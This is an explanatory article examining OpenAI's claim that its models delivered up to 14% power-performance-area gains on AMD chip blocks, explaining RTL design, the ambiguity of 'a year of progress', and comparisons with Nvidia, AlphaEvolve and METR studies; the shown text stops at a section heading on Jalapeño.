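# OpenAI's claim that its models made a year of chip-design progress in under five months

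## What OpenAI announced, and how a chip is designed

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that its AI models had improved circuits in a processor from Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). AMD designs central processing units (CPUs), which run general-purpose software, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once and do much of the computing for AI. OpenAI said the gain on AMD's flagship GPU design was up to 14%, and described the work as roughly a year of design progress in less than five months.

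Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, worded the claim slightly differently on social media. Cole (2026), in *Lisa Su Says Amd News Shows 14% PPA Gain With OpenAI*, quotes him as claiming "roughly an additional year of progress" on AMD's chip, which OpenAI's models had helped to deliver in under five months. He also called the results "unprecedented". The claim's significance depends largely on what a "year" means here, and on whether "additional" means beyond what AMD's engineers would have achieved anyway.

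OpenAI's announcement is a technical post, *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. It describes several pieces of work, including the AMD project, tests on small open-source processors, and changes to Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip for running AI models.

The AMD project concerned IP blocks (for "intellectual property"), which are reusable parts of a chip design, such as a multiplier array or a cache controller. AMD's engineers had already spent years optimizing the blocks involved. 凤凰网科技's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a detailed summary from the technology desk of the Chinese portal ifeng, reports that OpenAI's models rewrote the code for key blocks of the flagship GPU and improved some of them by as much as 14%. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacture, and others into production design files for later versions. The gains on key blocks of AMD's next flagship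 CPU were smaller, in single-digit percentages, and OpenAI said that AMD had verified them.

The percentages refer to power, performance and area (PPA). Power is the electricity a circuit draws, performance is how fast it works, and area is the silicon it takes up. Designers constantly trade these against one another. For example, a team can often make an adder faster by building more of it in parallel, but the larger circuit takes up more silicon and usually draws more electricity. An improvement in PPA means a better combination of the three, which can take quite different forms.

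### From specification to working chip

A chip begins as a specification. Architects decide which operations the chip must support, how fast it should run, how much power it may draw and how its parts will exchange data. They divide the chip into blocks, and a team of engineers designs each one.

The engineers then write each block as register-transfer-level code, or RTL. A digital chip runs on a clock signal that ticks a billion times a second or more. Between ticks, logic circuits compute results. At each tick, small storage circuits called registers capture those results and hold them for the next cycle. RTL specifies what the logic computes in each clock cycle and which registers keep the results. AMD's blocks are in SystemVerilog, a widely used language for writing RTL. It looks much like software, but a processor runs a program's instructions more or less in order. The circuits described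 in RTL all exist physically and operate at once, so an extra line of code can require extra silicon.

An engineer designing a unit that multiplies two numbers and adds a third could have it do everything in one clock cycle, or have it multiply in one cycle, store the product in registers, and add in the next. Engineers call the part of a calculation that happens in one cycle, between two sets of registers, a pipeline stage, so the second version has two stages. Both versions give the same answer. The single-stage version doesn't need the registers in the middle, but its signals have to get through all of the logic before the next tick, which may force a slower clock. The two-stage version can run on a faster clock and take new inputs at every tick, but it needs more registers and the power to drive them. The choice between them takes only a few lines of RTL, but it affects all three parts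 of PPA well before layout begins.

RTL is where OpenAI's models did their work. They rewrote AMD's SystemVerilog for circuits that calculate, control operations and move data.

After RTL comes logic synthesis, which automatically translates the code into a network of standard cells. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit, such as a logic gate or a one-bit register, from a library that suits a particular factory process. The software for this and the later steps is called electronic design automation (EDA), and its main suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence. The industry automated synthesis decades ago, but *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), gives a plausible explanation of what was left for a language model to find. A synthesis tool can simplify logic and choose good cells, but it can explore only a limited range of structures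 because the RTL already fixes where the registers sit and how many multipliers there are. Someone who rewrites the RTL can change those choices.

Synthesis also gives an estimate of area and speed, but only a first one, because the cells don't have positions yet. Engineers then use software to place the cells on the chip and route the wires between them, a step called physical design. Wires slow signals down and use power, and a long wire may need extra cells along it to boost the signal. The circuit may therefore turn out to be larger and slower than first estimated.

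Engineers may have to repeat some of these steps. When a timing report shows that a signal arrives too late, they may move some cells or change the RTL. If they change the RTL, the block has to go through synthesis and physical design again.

Before the design leaves the company, it has to pass final checks. Engineers confirm that the layout obeys the factory's geometric rules and matches the intended network of cells. They also confirm that signals arrive on time when the chip is hot or cold, when the voltage sags, and when the silicon comes out slightly faster or slower than usual. Throughout the project, whenever teams transform a circuit, they also run equivalence checking, which uses software to prove that the new version behaves as the original did. In the AMD work, OpenAI's models used Synopsys tools to test whether each rewrite preserved the block's behaviour and to assess the rewrite's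 effects on power, performance and area.

Tape-out is when the company sends the finished design to the factory. The name comes from the magnetic tapes that once carried the data. The factory makes masks, which are stencils for the chip's layers, and then spends months building up the layers on silicon wafers. A mistake found after tape-out is expensive because fixing it can require new masks and another run through the factory.

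Bring-up follows, when the first chips come back and engineers switch them on, look for faults, and measure their speed and power use. Until then, all speed and power figures are software estimates. OpenAI reported that bring-up had confirmed the model-made changes to Jalapeño, but it reported no such confirmation for AMD's chips.

### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI did not name the products, and AMD had not confirmed them when the Chinese hardware site Kuai Keji (快科技) published *AI造芯真能成！一年的活5个月干完* (2026) on 21 November. Observers have linked them to AMD's upcoming architectures, RDNA 5 and CDNA 5 for GPUs and Zen 6 for CPUs, but the site said no official statement supports the link. RDNA is AMD's line for gaming and CDNA its line for data centres, so it is unclear from the words "flagship GPU" alone whether the improved chip will run AI models.

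OpenAI also did not split the 14% between power, performance and area. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers score a block by multiplying its power by its area and dividing by its speed, so that a lower score is better. (OpenAI may have used a different measure.) The score improves by 14% if the block's area shrinks by 14% while its power and speed stay the same. It improves by about the same amount if the block draws 5% less power, takes up 5% less area and runs 5% faster, because 0.95 × 0.95 ÷ 1.05 is about 0.86. An operator with plenty of chips but too little electricity would gain little from the first change but something useful from the second.

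"Up to" means that 14% was the best result among the blocks. The typical gain was presumably lower, by an unknown amount. A block is also only part of a chip, so if the best block had occupied a tenth of the GPU and lost 14% of its area, the whole GPU would shrink by 1.4%. Some headlines obscure this distinction. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) applied the percentage to the whole GPU design, although its subheading was more cautious about the timing, with a year of development "allegedly condensed into under 5 months". Both 快科技 and 凤凰网科技 warned readers not to take the 14% as a gain in the finished GPU's performance.

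As 雷峰网 pointed out, OpenAI has not published the modified netlists, the files that list a circuit's cells and the connections between them. Outsiders therefore cannot check the circuits and have to trust the two companies about the size of the gain. OpenAI may have an innocent reason for withholding the files, since no chip company wants to give competitors the details of an unreleased flagship.

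Most importantly, the announcement includes no measurements of finished AMD chips. Tape-out shows that AMD was willing to build the changed circuits, but not how the chips will perform, and the 14% is almost certainly a figure from design software. The companies have also not said when the products will go on sale, so it is unclear when independent reviewers could compare them with their predecessors. Even then, nobody outside AMD could tell which part of the difference came from the models, because a new GPU differs from the old one in hundreds of ways.

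### AMD's response and its ties to OpenAI

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, endorsed the announcement in a short social media post. She wrote "Proud of these fantastic results" and credited engineers at both companies with "pushing the frontiers of chip design together", but gave no figures. OpenAI also says that AMD verified the CPU gains. Su's post is some evidence for the results, because the head of a listed company would be unlikely to celebrate ones that its own engineers disputed. It shows that AMD is pleased with the project, but doesn't confirm the 14% figure or the claim of a year's progress.

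AMD (2026) had already said more about the wider partnership in an account of its July 2026 Advancing AI event. It described engineers from the two companies working side by side on hardware, software and systems. OpenAI tells AMD early on where its models are heading and where the bottlenecks are, which AMD uses to plan its chips. According to AMD, this exchange had helped to shape its MI400 generation of data-centre GPUs and was continuing with the MI500 generation. The companies were also researching how AI could improve the systems on which it runs, but AMD's examples were all software: compilers, communication libraries, system configurations and kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a GPU. AMD did not mention rewriting circuits, although a project of almost five months that ended near the November announcement would have been under way by then.

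The two companies also have a large financial interest in each other. In October 2025 they signed an agreement under which OpenAI will deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several years and chip generations. The industry measures such deals by the electricity the equipment draws. Deployment of the first gigawatt was to start in the second half of 2026, and AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, expected the partnership to bring the company tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

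As part of the deal, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares on set terms, for up to 160 million AMD shares. That is roughly 10% of the company, according to PC Gamer's *AMD seals multi-year megadeal with OpenAI*. According to the joint announcement (OpenAI, 2025), the first portion vests, or takes effect, with the first gigawatt, and further portions vest as OpenAI's purchases grow towards 6 gigawatts. Vesting also depends on AMD's share price reaching certain targets and on OpenAI meeting technical and commercial milestones for putting the chips to use.

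AMD's shares closed at $530.14 on the day of the chip-design announcement. At that price, 160 million shares are worth about $85 billion, before subtracting what OpenAI would pay to exercise the warrant. OpenAI gains directly when investors think well of AMD's chips, and AMD gains when customers believe its next GPU had help that other chips did not get. Synopsys, whose tools checked the rewritten circuits, is also a partner. On 30 September it announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI that includes a specialized model called GPT-Synopsys (Synopsys, 2026).

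These interests are a reason to read the adjectives sceptically and to want the missing numbers, but a weaker reason to doubt that the models found real improvements. If a rewritten block fails in silicon, AMD pays for new masks and loses months, which good publicity would hardly make up for. AMD's decision to build some of the changes is therefore better evidence than anything either company has said. It suggests that the changes were safe and worth having, but is of little help in judging whether they amount to a year's work.

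AMD's shares rose 5.3% on 18 November, and Cole interpreted the rise as a sign that investors saw more than a laboratory result. But EconoTimes' *AMD Shares Gain 5.3% as OpenAI Reports Chip-Design Improvements* (2026) also noted a report that the game Grand Theft Auto VI would use AMD's image-upscaling technology on one of Microsoft's Xbox consoles. The price data do not establish that either item caused the rise, so they do not independently confirm OpenAI's claim.

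## What the year of progress is measured against

OpenAI's claim rests on two comparisons, and the company has described only one of them. webindia123's *AI models deliver up to 14% chip design gains in AMD collaboration* (2026), an agency report that stays close to OpenAI's wording, describes the GPU gains as "relative to heavily optimised baselines". Here the baseline is the circuit block as AMD's engineers had left it before the models started work, and the 14% is the difference between that circuit and the rewritten one. The year of progress needs a different baseline, which is how fast AMD would have improved the same blocks without the models. OpenAI has published no figure for that speed, and "a year of progress" could refer to several different things.

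### What a "year" could mean

The most natural reading of "a year of progress" is the amount a block's PPA normally improves in a year as engineers revise it from one version of a chip to the next. On this reading, the claim is that the models delivered that improvement in under five months. AMD could check this from its own records if it has kept comparable PPA reports for successive versions.

A year could also be an amount of labour. Someone at AMD may have looked at the list of changes and judged that its engineers would have needed a year to find and write them. The amount of labour then depends on how many engineers that person had in mind. Suppose six people normally look after a set of blocks, so that a normal year takes 72 engineer-months. If the same six made the same progress in five months with the models, they used 30 engineer-months, and the labour fell by a factor of 2.4. But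 if OpenAI lent the project six more engineers, the total was 60 engineer-months and the labour fell by a factor of only 1.2, even though the work still took five months.

The comparison also depends on how long AMD's normal workflow takes. An engineer with a good idea still has to write the RTL, wait for synthesis and physical design, read the reports, try again and get the change through review, and much of that time is spent waiting. A model that runs many attempts in parallel could finish the work sooner without saving much labour. It could also save a lot of labour on a task that wasn't delaying the project.

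Finally, a "year" could mean that the GPU goes on sale twelve months sooner. This would be the most valuable result for AMD and its customers, but OpenAI's wording supports this reading least. "Progress" does not necessarily mean an earlier launch, and AMD put some of the changes into a design it was already about to send for manufacture.

OpenAI's phrase allows the first three readings. Some press coverage narrowed the phrase or moved it towards the fourth. 凤凰网科技 reported design progress that "normally" takes about a year (通常需要约一年), which suggests that someone had established a norm. 快科技 ran a headline about a year's work done in five months, which is a claim about labour. Ferreira's subheading turned the year of progress into a year's worth of "chip development", which a reader could easily take to mean the whole job of producing a chip, including parts the models did not touch.

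When OpenAI (2026) unveiled its Jalapeño chip in June with its partner Broadcom, it said that the chip had gone from design to production in nine months, "accelerated by OpenAI's models". That figure depends on which events are chosen as the start and end, because OpenAI had been using its GPT-4o model on the design since early 2025, well over a year before the unveiling. It also doesn't show how long the job would have taken without the models. Unlike OpenAI's statement about AMD, though, the Jalapeño claim is clearly about time to production.

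OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, AI for Chip Design* also lists the two benefits separately, giving the team's goal as helping engineers "develop better chips and shorten design cycles". A design team can finish the same circuit early or use all the time it has to produce a better one. The benefit OpenAI has reported from AMD looks like a better circuit rather than an earlier finish.

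The start and end of the five months are also uncertain. A project like this begins slowly, while lawyers agree on access to the code and engineers connect the models to the design tools. The count may have started then, or when the first model run began. It may have ended when the models produced their last useful change, or when AMD had finished checking it. A normal year at AMD includes all of the checking, so a fair comparison would have to include the time spent checking the models' changes too.

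### The arithmetic of the pace

Making twelve months of progress in five months is a speedup of 2.4 times. OpenAI said "less than" five months, so 2.4 is the minimum, and four months would make it 3. Brockman's version of the claim describes the year as "additional", which could imply a larger speedup. If AMD's engineers kept up their normal progress during those five months and the models added a year to it, the blocks advanced by 17 months in five, a speedup of 3.4 times. He may not have meant "additional" so strictly.

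To convert these factors into circuit gains, we need to know how much AMD gains in a normal year. Suppose it gains 14%, measured as a rise in a score where higher is better. Because gains compound, five normal months would multiply the score by 1.14 to the power 5/12, or about 1.056, a gain of 5.6%. AMD would have made that gain without the models, so their own contribution is a factor of 1.14 divided by 1.056, or about 1.08, a gain of 8%. If the new pace lasted twelve months, it would multiply the score by 1.14 to the power 12/5, or about 1.37, a gain of 37%.

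The results change a good deal with the assumed normal year:

| Normal gain in a year | Gain in five normal months | Gain in a year at 2.4 times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 5.6% | 37% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 26% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 12% |

There is no particular reason to prefer the first row. OpenAI gave 14% as its best result and described the progress as a year's worth, but the two figures may not describe the same blocks, and they fit together badly if they do. Engineers who have spent years on a block have usually found most of the possible improvements, so another normal year of work should bring only a small gain. If that gain were 3%, a 14% gain would equal more than four years of work, and OpenAI would have understated its best result. The year is more likely a rough description of the whole project, in which most blocks gained much less than 14%, though this is a guess.

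A buyer can't work out the missing number from AMD's products either. A new GPU differs from the old one in too many ways to tell how much of the improvement came from engineers refining a multiplier.

The last column of the table also assumes that the pace holds. There is good reason to doubt this, because a new method tends to find its easiest gains first. Human engineers leave behind improvements that they did not think of or had no time to try. The first thorough search with a new tool finds those, so the next search has fewer left.

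Suppose, for illustration, that the models gain 14% on a block in their first five months, half of that in the next five, and half again in each five-month period after that. The gain after a year is then about 24%, compared with 37% at a constant pace. Even if the search went on forever, the total gain would approach only about 31%, still less than one year's gain at the constant pace.

The halving is arbitrary, and there are two reasons to doubt it. OpenAI keeps releasing stronger models, which may find changes that earlier ones missed. AMD's engineers also keep writing new blocks that haven't yet had years of optimization. I expect stronger models to matter more in the short run, but the AMD project provides only one result over one period, which isn't enough to show whether progress is slowing.

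### What a 14% gain in PPA could be

The 14% is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI gave one number for power, area and delay (the time a signal takes to get through the circuit), and there is no standard formula for combining the three. One common approach is to multiply them, with a lower product being better. By that measure, a rewrite that cuts all three by 5% scores about the same (14.3%) as one that only makes the circuit 14% smaller.

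A circuit can also earn the same score while getting worse on one measure. If power falls by 20% and area by 5% while delay rises by 13%, the product still falls by about 14%. That trade would be useless in most of a GPU, because many blocks share a clock, and a block that becomes 13% slower may miss the clock tick that the others can meet. The score alone would not rule out such a change, but AMD's engineers would be unlikely to accept it in a block that had no time to spare, so the real gains are presumably more sensible.

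"14%" could describe a modest improvement or a very large one, depending on the formula. If OpenAI averaged the three percentages, the rewrite that cut each quantity by 5% would count as a 5% improvement. A 14% improvement could then mean a 14% cut in each quantity, which would reduce the product of the three by 36%.

A percentage increase in speed is worth more than the same percentage reduction in power. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes AMD's most advanced chips, advertises its N2 process as offering 10–15% more speed than its N3E process at the same power, or 25–30% less power at the same speed. Designers can trade one for the other, mostly by changing the voltage. At roughly that rate, 14% more speed is worth about twice as much as 14% less power. TSMC's wording is also a good model for reporting PPA, since it specifies which quantity changes and which stays fixed.

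OpenAI was much clearer about Jalapeño. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI estimated that changes proposed by its models had cut standard-cell area by about 13% in the chip's vector unit and 10% in its matrix unit, the parts that do arithmetic on lists and grids of numbers. It also reported the delay for two individual circuits, a multiplier and an adder. The models made each about 15% smaller, and they cut the multiplier's delay from two clock cycles to one while the adder's stayed at two. Readers can tell that the multiplier improved more only because OpenAI reported area and delay separately.

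The two circuits shrank by about 15%, but the matrix unit as a whole shrank by 10%. For AMD, OpenAI reported only the top of the range, using "up to".

What we can infer about the other results from the best one depends on how many there were. Suppose the gains on different blocks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the models worked on five blocks and the best gained 14%, the average was probably around 9%. If they worked on fifty, we would expect the best to reach 14% even if the average were only 5%. An average of 9% across AMD's most heavily tuned blocks would be remarkable, while 5% would still be useful but might be what an engineer could find in a good year without a language model.

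The best result may also owe something to luck, because synthesis and layout software can give slightly different results after trivial changes to its input. AMD could remove this doubt by publishing the median gain or a list of all the blocks it tried.

### Claims with clearer baselines

Greg Brockman made a more modest claim in October 2025, when he discussed Jalapeño on OpenAI's podcast. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* summarizes it as optimizations that would have taken human designers weeks to identify. Brockman said of the method, "You take components that humans have already optimized and just pour compute into it". He said he did not think any of the changes were beyond human designers. According to him, when OpenAI's experts looked at one afterwards, it had usually been on their own list, but about twenty items down, and they would have needed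 another month to get to it.

This is a claim about people's time, and its baseline is the same engineers working through the same list. It also suggests how someone could arrive at a "year of progress" in the AMD project. If twelve useful changes would each take an engineer a month, one engineer would need a year to make them all, while twelve engineers working in parallel would need a month. Both figures would be correct, but the year sounds more impressive.

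Brockman's account also supports the suspicion that the pace will slow. Once the models have worked through the list of things that engineers never got round to, further progress will require ideas that no one had listed. The models may well produce them, as they have in other fields, but his remarks are not evidence that they had done so in chip design by 2025.

His adjectives are also a rough guide to how OpenAI describes its results. On the podcast he spoke of "massive area reductions". OpenAI later published reductions of 13% and 10% for Jalapeño's two main computing units. Those are good results for circuits that people had already optimized, but most readers would probably expect larger reductions from the word "massive".

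Nvidia, AMD's main competitor in GPUs, has given a much better-defined comparison. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, discussed AI in chip design with Jeff Dean of Google at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026. One of Dally's examples was the standard-cell library. Nvidia has to redraw the library's 2,500 to 3,000 cells whenever it moves to a new factory process, because the rules for drawing transistors and wires change. Dally said this used to take eight people about ten months. A program that Nvidia trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, now does it overnight on one GPU, and he said the cells match or beat the human designs in size, power and delay.

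Here the baseline is 80 engineer-months, which can be worked out from the staff and calendar time Dally gave. He also specified the computer. The task has a fixed beginning and end, and the old and new methods both produce a complete library. Dally's figures are round numbers from an onstage conversation, and they leave out the years Nvidia's researchers spent developing the program and any time engineers now spend checking its output. But an error of a factor of two would hardly affect the conclusion, as it would with a claimed factor of only 2.4.

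The same example shows why we can't infer much about the schedule from a large saving on one task. The task went from ten months to one night, but nobody has suggested that Nvidia's GPUs now come out ten months sooner. Finishing the cell library faster can bring the chip forward only if the rest of the project is waiting for it. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, Dally dreams of telling a model to design a new GPU and going skiing for a couple of days while it works, and he used the talk to explain how far Nvidia still is from that.

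AMD's task was harder to define than Nvidia's, because an engineer can always try one more way to improve a block. The old method therefore had no clear finishing point, and someone had to estimate when AMD's engineers would have reached the same result with it.

### How far estimates can miss

People are bad at this kind of estimate, even about their own work. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues. Sixteen software developers supplied 246 real tasks from large projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools on. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

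A task that needed 100 minutes without AI took the developers 119 minutes with it, though they thought it had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If OpenAI's factor of 2.4 were also an impression, and too high by the same proportion, the true factor would be 1.6, and the project would have made eight months of progress in five. That would still be a good result, though probably nobody would call it unprecedented.

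METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. Developers returning from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small slowdown. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger than measured, because developers' reluctance to work without AI had skewed the results. Some developers would not take part if they might have to work without it, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, presumably the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

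Models have improved enormously since both trials, and neither trial involved circuits, so the results can't be used to estimate how much time AMD's engineers saved. They can help readers judge how much to trust a time saving that nobody measured. Developers in the first trial, in 2025, overestimated the benefit, and METR's own measurement in the second, a few months later, probably understated it.

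This matters much more for OpenAI's claim of a year's progress than for its 14% figure. Design software calculates a block's power, delay and area, but no software calculates how long the engineers would have taken without the models. If AMD worked out the year from its records of past PPA gains, the claim is fairly reliable. If someone asked the engineers how long the changes would have taken them, METR's first trial is a reason to be cautious. OpenAI has not said which method was used.

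### A comparison that would settle it

AMD could easily narrow the question by publishing the percentage by which the same blocks improved in each of the previous three years, adjusted for any change of factory process, without revealing the circuits themselves. Those figures would establish what a normal year is, at least if "progress" means circuit quality. But they would not show what the models contributed, because AMD may have put its best engineers on the project or chosen blocks it already suspected could be improved.

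To measure the models' effect, AMD would need to implement the same blocks with and without them. Two teams of similar experience would start from identical RTL, with the same cell library, clock target and version of the design software. One team would use the models on a randomly chosen half of the blocks, and the other team would use them on the rest, so that a stronger team could not bias the result. Both would agree beforehand on how to score power, performance and area. They would take the measurements after physical design and report every block, including the failures.

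The teams would also have to count their costs. Brockman described pouring compute into a component, and that compute costs money. Suppose that the computing for the project cost $2 million and that an experienced chip engineer costs $400,000 a year. The same money would pay for five engineer-years, or twelve more engineers for five months. A fair comparison would therefore let a team without the models spend the same amount on extra people or on more runs of conventional design software. If that team did equally well, the comparison would show only that spending more money speeds up chip design.

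After five months, AMD would know the difference in power, performance and area between the two sets of results. It should then let the engineers without models keep working until their blocks were as good as the ones designed with models. If that took until the twelfth month, OpenAI's description would be right.

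## How the models rewrite a circuit

OpenAI's models worked from the same material as AMD's engineers, the RTL of each block. 雷峰网 lists the kinds of change OpenAI describes: using different logic for the same operation, dividing the work differently between pipeline stages, letting several operations share hardware, and storing less data between stages. These are old circuit-design techniques, and they all affect how many layers of logic a signal passes through on its way to the result and at which clock ticks it is held in a register.

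### The kinds of change

A circuit can add two numbers the way children learn to at school, working from right to left and carrying into the next column whenever one overflows. Such an adder is small but slow, because in a 64-bit addition the carry into the last column may depend on all 63 columns before it. A faster adder uses more cells to work out, for every column at once, whether it will produce a carry or pass one along. It then combines these results for pairs of neighbouring columns, then for groups of four, eight and so on. It has all the carries after about six rounds, because 2⁶ = 64. Designers can group the columns in an enormous number of ways, which all give the same sum but differ in size, speed and wiring.

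Nvidia's PrefixRL program uses reinforcement learning to search through these groupings. It earns a reward for adders that are fast enough and use little area and power. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, PrefixRL's 64-bit adder takes up 25% less area than an equivalent one from industry-standard design tools. Bill Dally called the resulting circuits "bizarre" and said they were 20% to 30% better than human designs. Engineers have been designing adders for as long as there have been computers, so if they had left that much room for improvement, it is easier to believe that OpenAI's models found improvements in AMD's blocks.

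Moving work between pipeline stages can help because the slowest stage limits the clock speed. If one stage takes 700 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and the next takes 400, the clock can tick only every 700 picoseconds, and the faster stage is idle almost half the time. Moving 150 picoseconds' worth of logic to the other side of the registers makes both stages 550 picoseconds long, and the clock can run 27% faster. A designer who doesn't need a faster clock can use the spare time to save area, by replacing large, fast logic with smaller, slower logic. If two stages together fit into one tick, the designer can also merge them and remove the registers between them.

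Two operations can share hardware if they never happen in the same cycle. For example, a block may have an adder and a separate subtractor but use only one at a time. Subtracting a binary number gives the same result as inverting all its bits, adding it, and adding one more, so a single adder with a row of small inverting gates in front can do both jobs. A shared unit usually also needs selectors, small circuits that steer the right inputs into it. 雷峰网 points out that these lengthen the signal's path, and that one operation may have to wait for another. Sharing is still often worthwhile for a large multiplier, but rarely for a few gates.

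Storing fewer bits saves area and power. A register bit takes as much area as several simple gates, and the clock signal drives it at every tick, which uses power even when the stored value stays the same. Designers can switch off the clock to idle registers, but that takes extra logic. Suppose one stage multiplies two 16-bit numbers and stores the 32-bit product, and the next stage rounds the product to 16 bits. If the first stage has time to round before the tick, the registers need to hold only half as many bits. This edit also moves work between stages, and a single rewrite often combines several kinds of change.

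### What logic synthesis leaves alone

Synthesis tools already make some of these improvements. When the RTL contains a plus sign, they choose one of several kinds of adder based on how much time the addition can take. They also remove duplicate logic and can rearrange a long chain of gates into a shallower network.

However, the tool normally changes only the logic between the registers in the RTL. Each register must still hold the value that the RTL specifies at every clock tick.

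This restriction is partly deliberate, because if every register in the finished circuit has a counterpart in the RTL, checking software can compare the two versions one piece of logic at a time. Many synthesis tools can move registers automatically, which engineers call retiming, but this normally keeps the number of stages the same. Engineers often limit retiming because it makes a circuit harder to check and debug. A tool also cannot deliver a result one tick early without a change to the RTL, which specifies when the result appears. A neighbouring block may rely on that timing.

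The tool also lacks information that an engineer has. An engineer may know that a processor never issues two particular instructions together, so their circuits could share a multiplier, or that the top bits of some number are always zero because of how another block prepares it. A tool working on one block can't use such a fact if it appears only in a specification, a comment or another block's code. A language model can read all of these and propose a circuit that relies on the fact. But it may have misunderstood the specification, so each proposal needs a check that the block still behaves correctly.

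An improvement to the RTL doesn't necessarily improve the chip, as an earlier project at Google illustrates. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions are used as the basis for further changes. Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe applying the system to an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Engineers had already heavily optimized the circuit, which was part of the unit that multiplies matrices. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. The TPU designers confirmed that the rewrite was correct, and Google put it into an upcoming TPU.

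But according to the same paper, the synthesis tools had found this improvement on their own. The cleaner RTL was still useful, but the manufactured circuit might have been just as small without it. To avoid counting such savings, engineers have to synthesize both the old and new code and compare the results. OpenAI did this at least for the two individual Jalapeño circuits it described, since 凤凰网科技 reports their savings as cell area after synthesis.

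### An example: a dot product of sixteen pairs

To calculate a dot product, a circuit multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the products. AI chips do this constantly because they multiply matrices, and each entry in the resulting matrix is a dot product. 雷峰网 uses a dot product of sixteen pairs of 8-bit integers to explain how a rewrite can save hardware. This example is not one of OpenAI's circuits, but it is simple enough to work through in full.

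An 8-bit integer can be anything from 0 to 255 (ignoring negative numbers). The largest product of two such integers is 255 × 255 = 65,025, which fits into 16 bits. The largest sum of sixteen such products is 1,040,400, which fits into 20 bits.

Adding up sixteen products takes 15 additions, because each addition leaves one number fewer. The simplest arrangement is a chain, which adds the first two products, then adds the third to their sum, and so on. Each addition after the first needs the result of the one before, so the chain is 15 additions deep. A balanced tree instead adds the products in pairs, then adds the eight sums in pairs, and so on until one number remains. This also takes 15 additions (8 + 4 + 2 + 1), but the tree is only 4 deep. The tree also needs slightly less hardware, because fewer of its adders handle large partial sums. Its adders' outputs total 266 bits, compared with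 289 for the chain.

A good synthesis tool may turn the chain into a tree by itself if the RTL describes the whole sum as one expression within a single clock cycle. But if the RTL puts registers partway along the chain, the tool will normally leave them there.

If the circuit uses the tree and has two pipeline stages, the designer has to decide where to put the registers between them. They could go directly after the multipliers, where they would have to hold sixteen 16-bit products, or 256 bits. Each level of the tree halves the number of values but makes them only one bit wider. After two levels there are four 18-bit sums, so registers placed there would hold only 72 bits.

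The price is a longer first stage, which now has to fit the multiplication and two levels of addition into one tick. To see when this is worthwhile, suppose that a multiplication takes 400 picoseconds and each level of addition takes 100:

| Position of the registers | Bits stored | First stage | Second stage | Fastest clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the multipliers | 16 × 16 = 256 | 400 ps | 400 ps | 2.5 GHz |
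| After one level of addition | 8 × 17 = 136 | 500 ps | 300 ps | 2.0 GHz |
| After two levels | 4 × 18 = 72 | 600 ps | 200 ps | 1.7 GHz |
| After three levels | 2 × 19 = 38 | 700 ps | 100 ps | 1.4 GHz |

These delays are simplified. In a real circuit, an addition can start before the previous one has finished, and the registers also add some delay.

If the chip runs at 2.5 GHz, the registers have to stay directly after the multipliers. At 1.6 GHz, the designer can move them down two levels and save 184 of the 256 bits without slowing the clock or delaying the result. The best position therefore depends on the target clock speed and the speed of the factory's transistors, both of which may change between versions of a chip. A position that was sensible for an older process may no longer be the best one. This could explain some of the improvements in AMD's blocks, though OpenAI has not said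 so.

Removing 184 register bits saves nearly 12% of the circuit's area, by a rough estimate, without changing the arithmetic. This assumes that each multiplier takes up the area of 400 simple gates, and each bit of an adder or register the area of 6. The sixteen multipliers then take up 6,400 gates, the adders about 1,600 and the original registers about 1,500, for a total of 9,500. Removing the 184 bits saves about 1,100 of these. At 1.6 GHz, though, a tick lasts 625 picoseconds and the first stage takes 600, which leaves only 25 to spare. The synthesis tool may have to use larger, faster cells to fit the first stage within a tick, and those would use up some of the saving.

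A designer could also change the logic so that the circuit starts adding before it has finished each product. A multiplier's last step is usually an ordinary addition, in which carries travel from one end of the number to the other. A simpler circuit can turn three numbers into two with the same total without passing any carries along. By using it repeatedly, the designer can reduce everything in the dot product to two numbers and do one full addition at the end, instead of one in every multiplier and at every level of the tree. Storing two numbers for each unfinished sum takes more register bits than storing one, so this change also affects the best position for the registers. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with choices like these, which gives a program that can try hundreds of them an advantage over an engineer who has time for five.

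All of this is safe for integers, which give the same sum in any order. AI chips also use floating-point numbers, which store a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged, because the format has too few digits to record the difference. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas a circuit that subtracts first and then adds 1 gets 1.

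Turning a floating-point chain into a tree can therefore change the results slightly. 雷峰网 adds that a rewritten circuit has to follow the rules for infinities, invalid results and error flags. OpenAI writes most of the software that Jalapeño runs, so it may be able to accept slightly different rounding there. AMD has less freedom because its customers expect its GPUs to round as documented.

### The changes to Jalapeño

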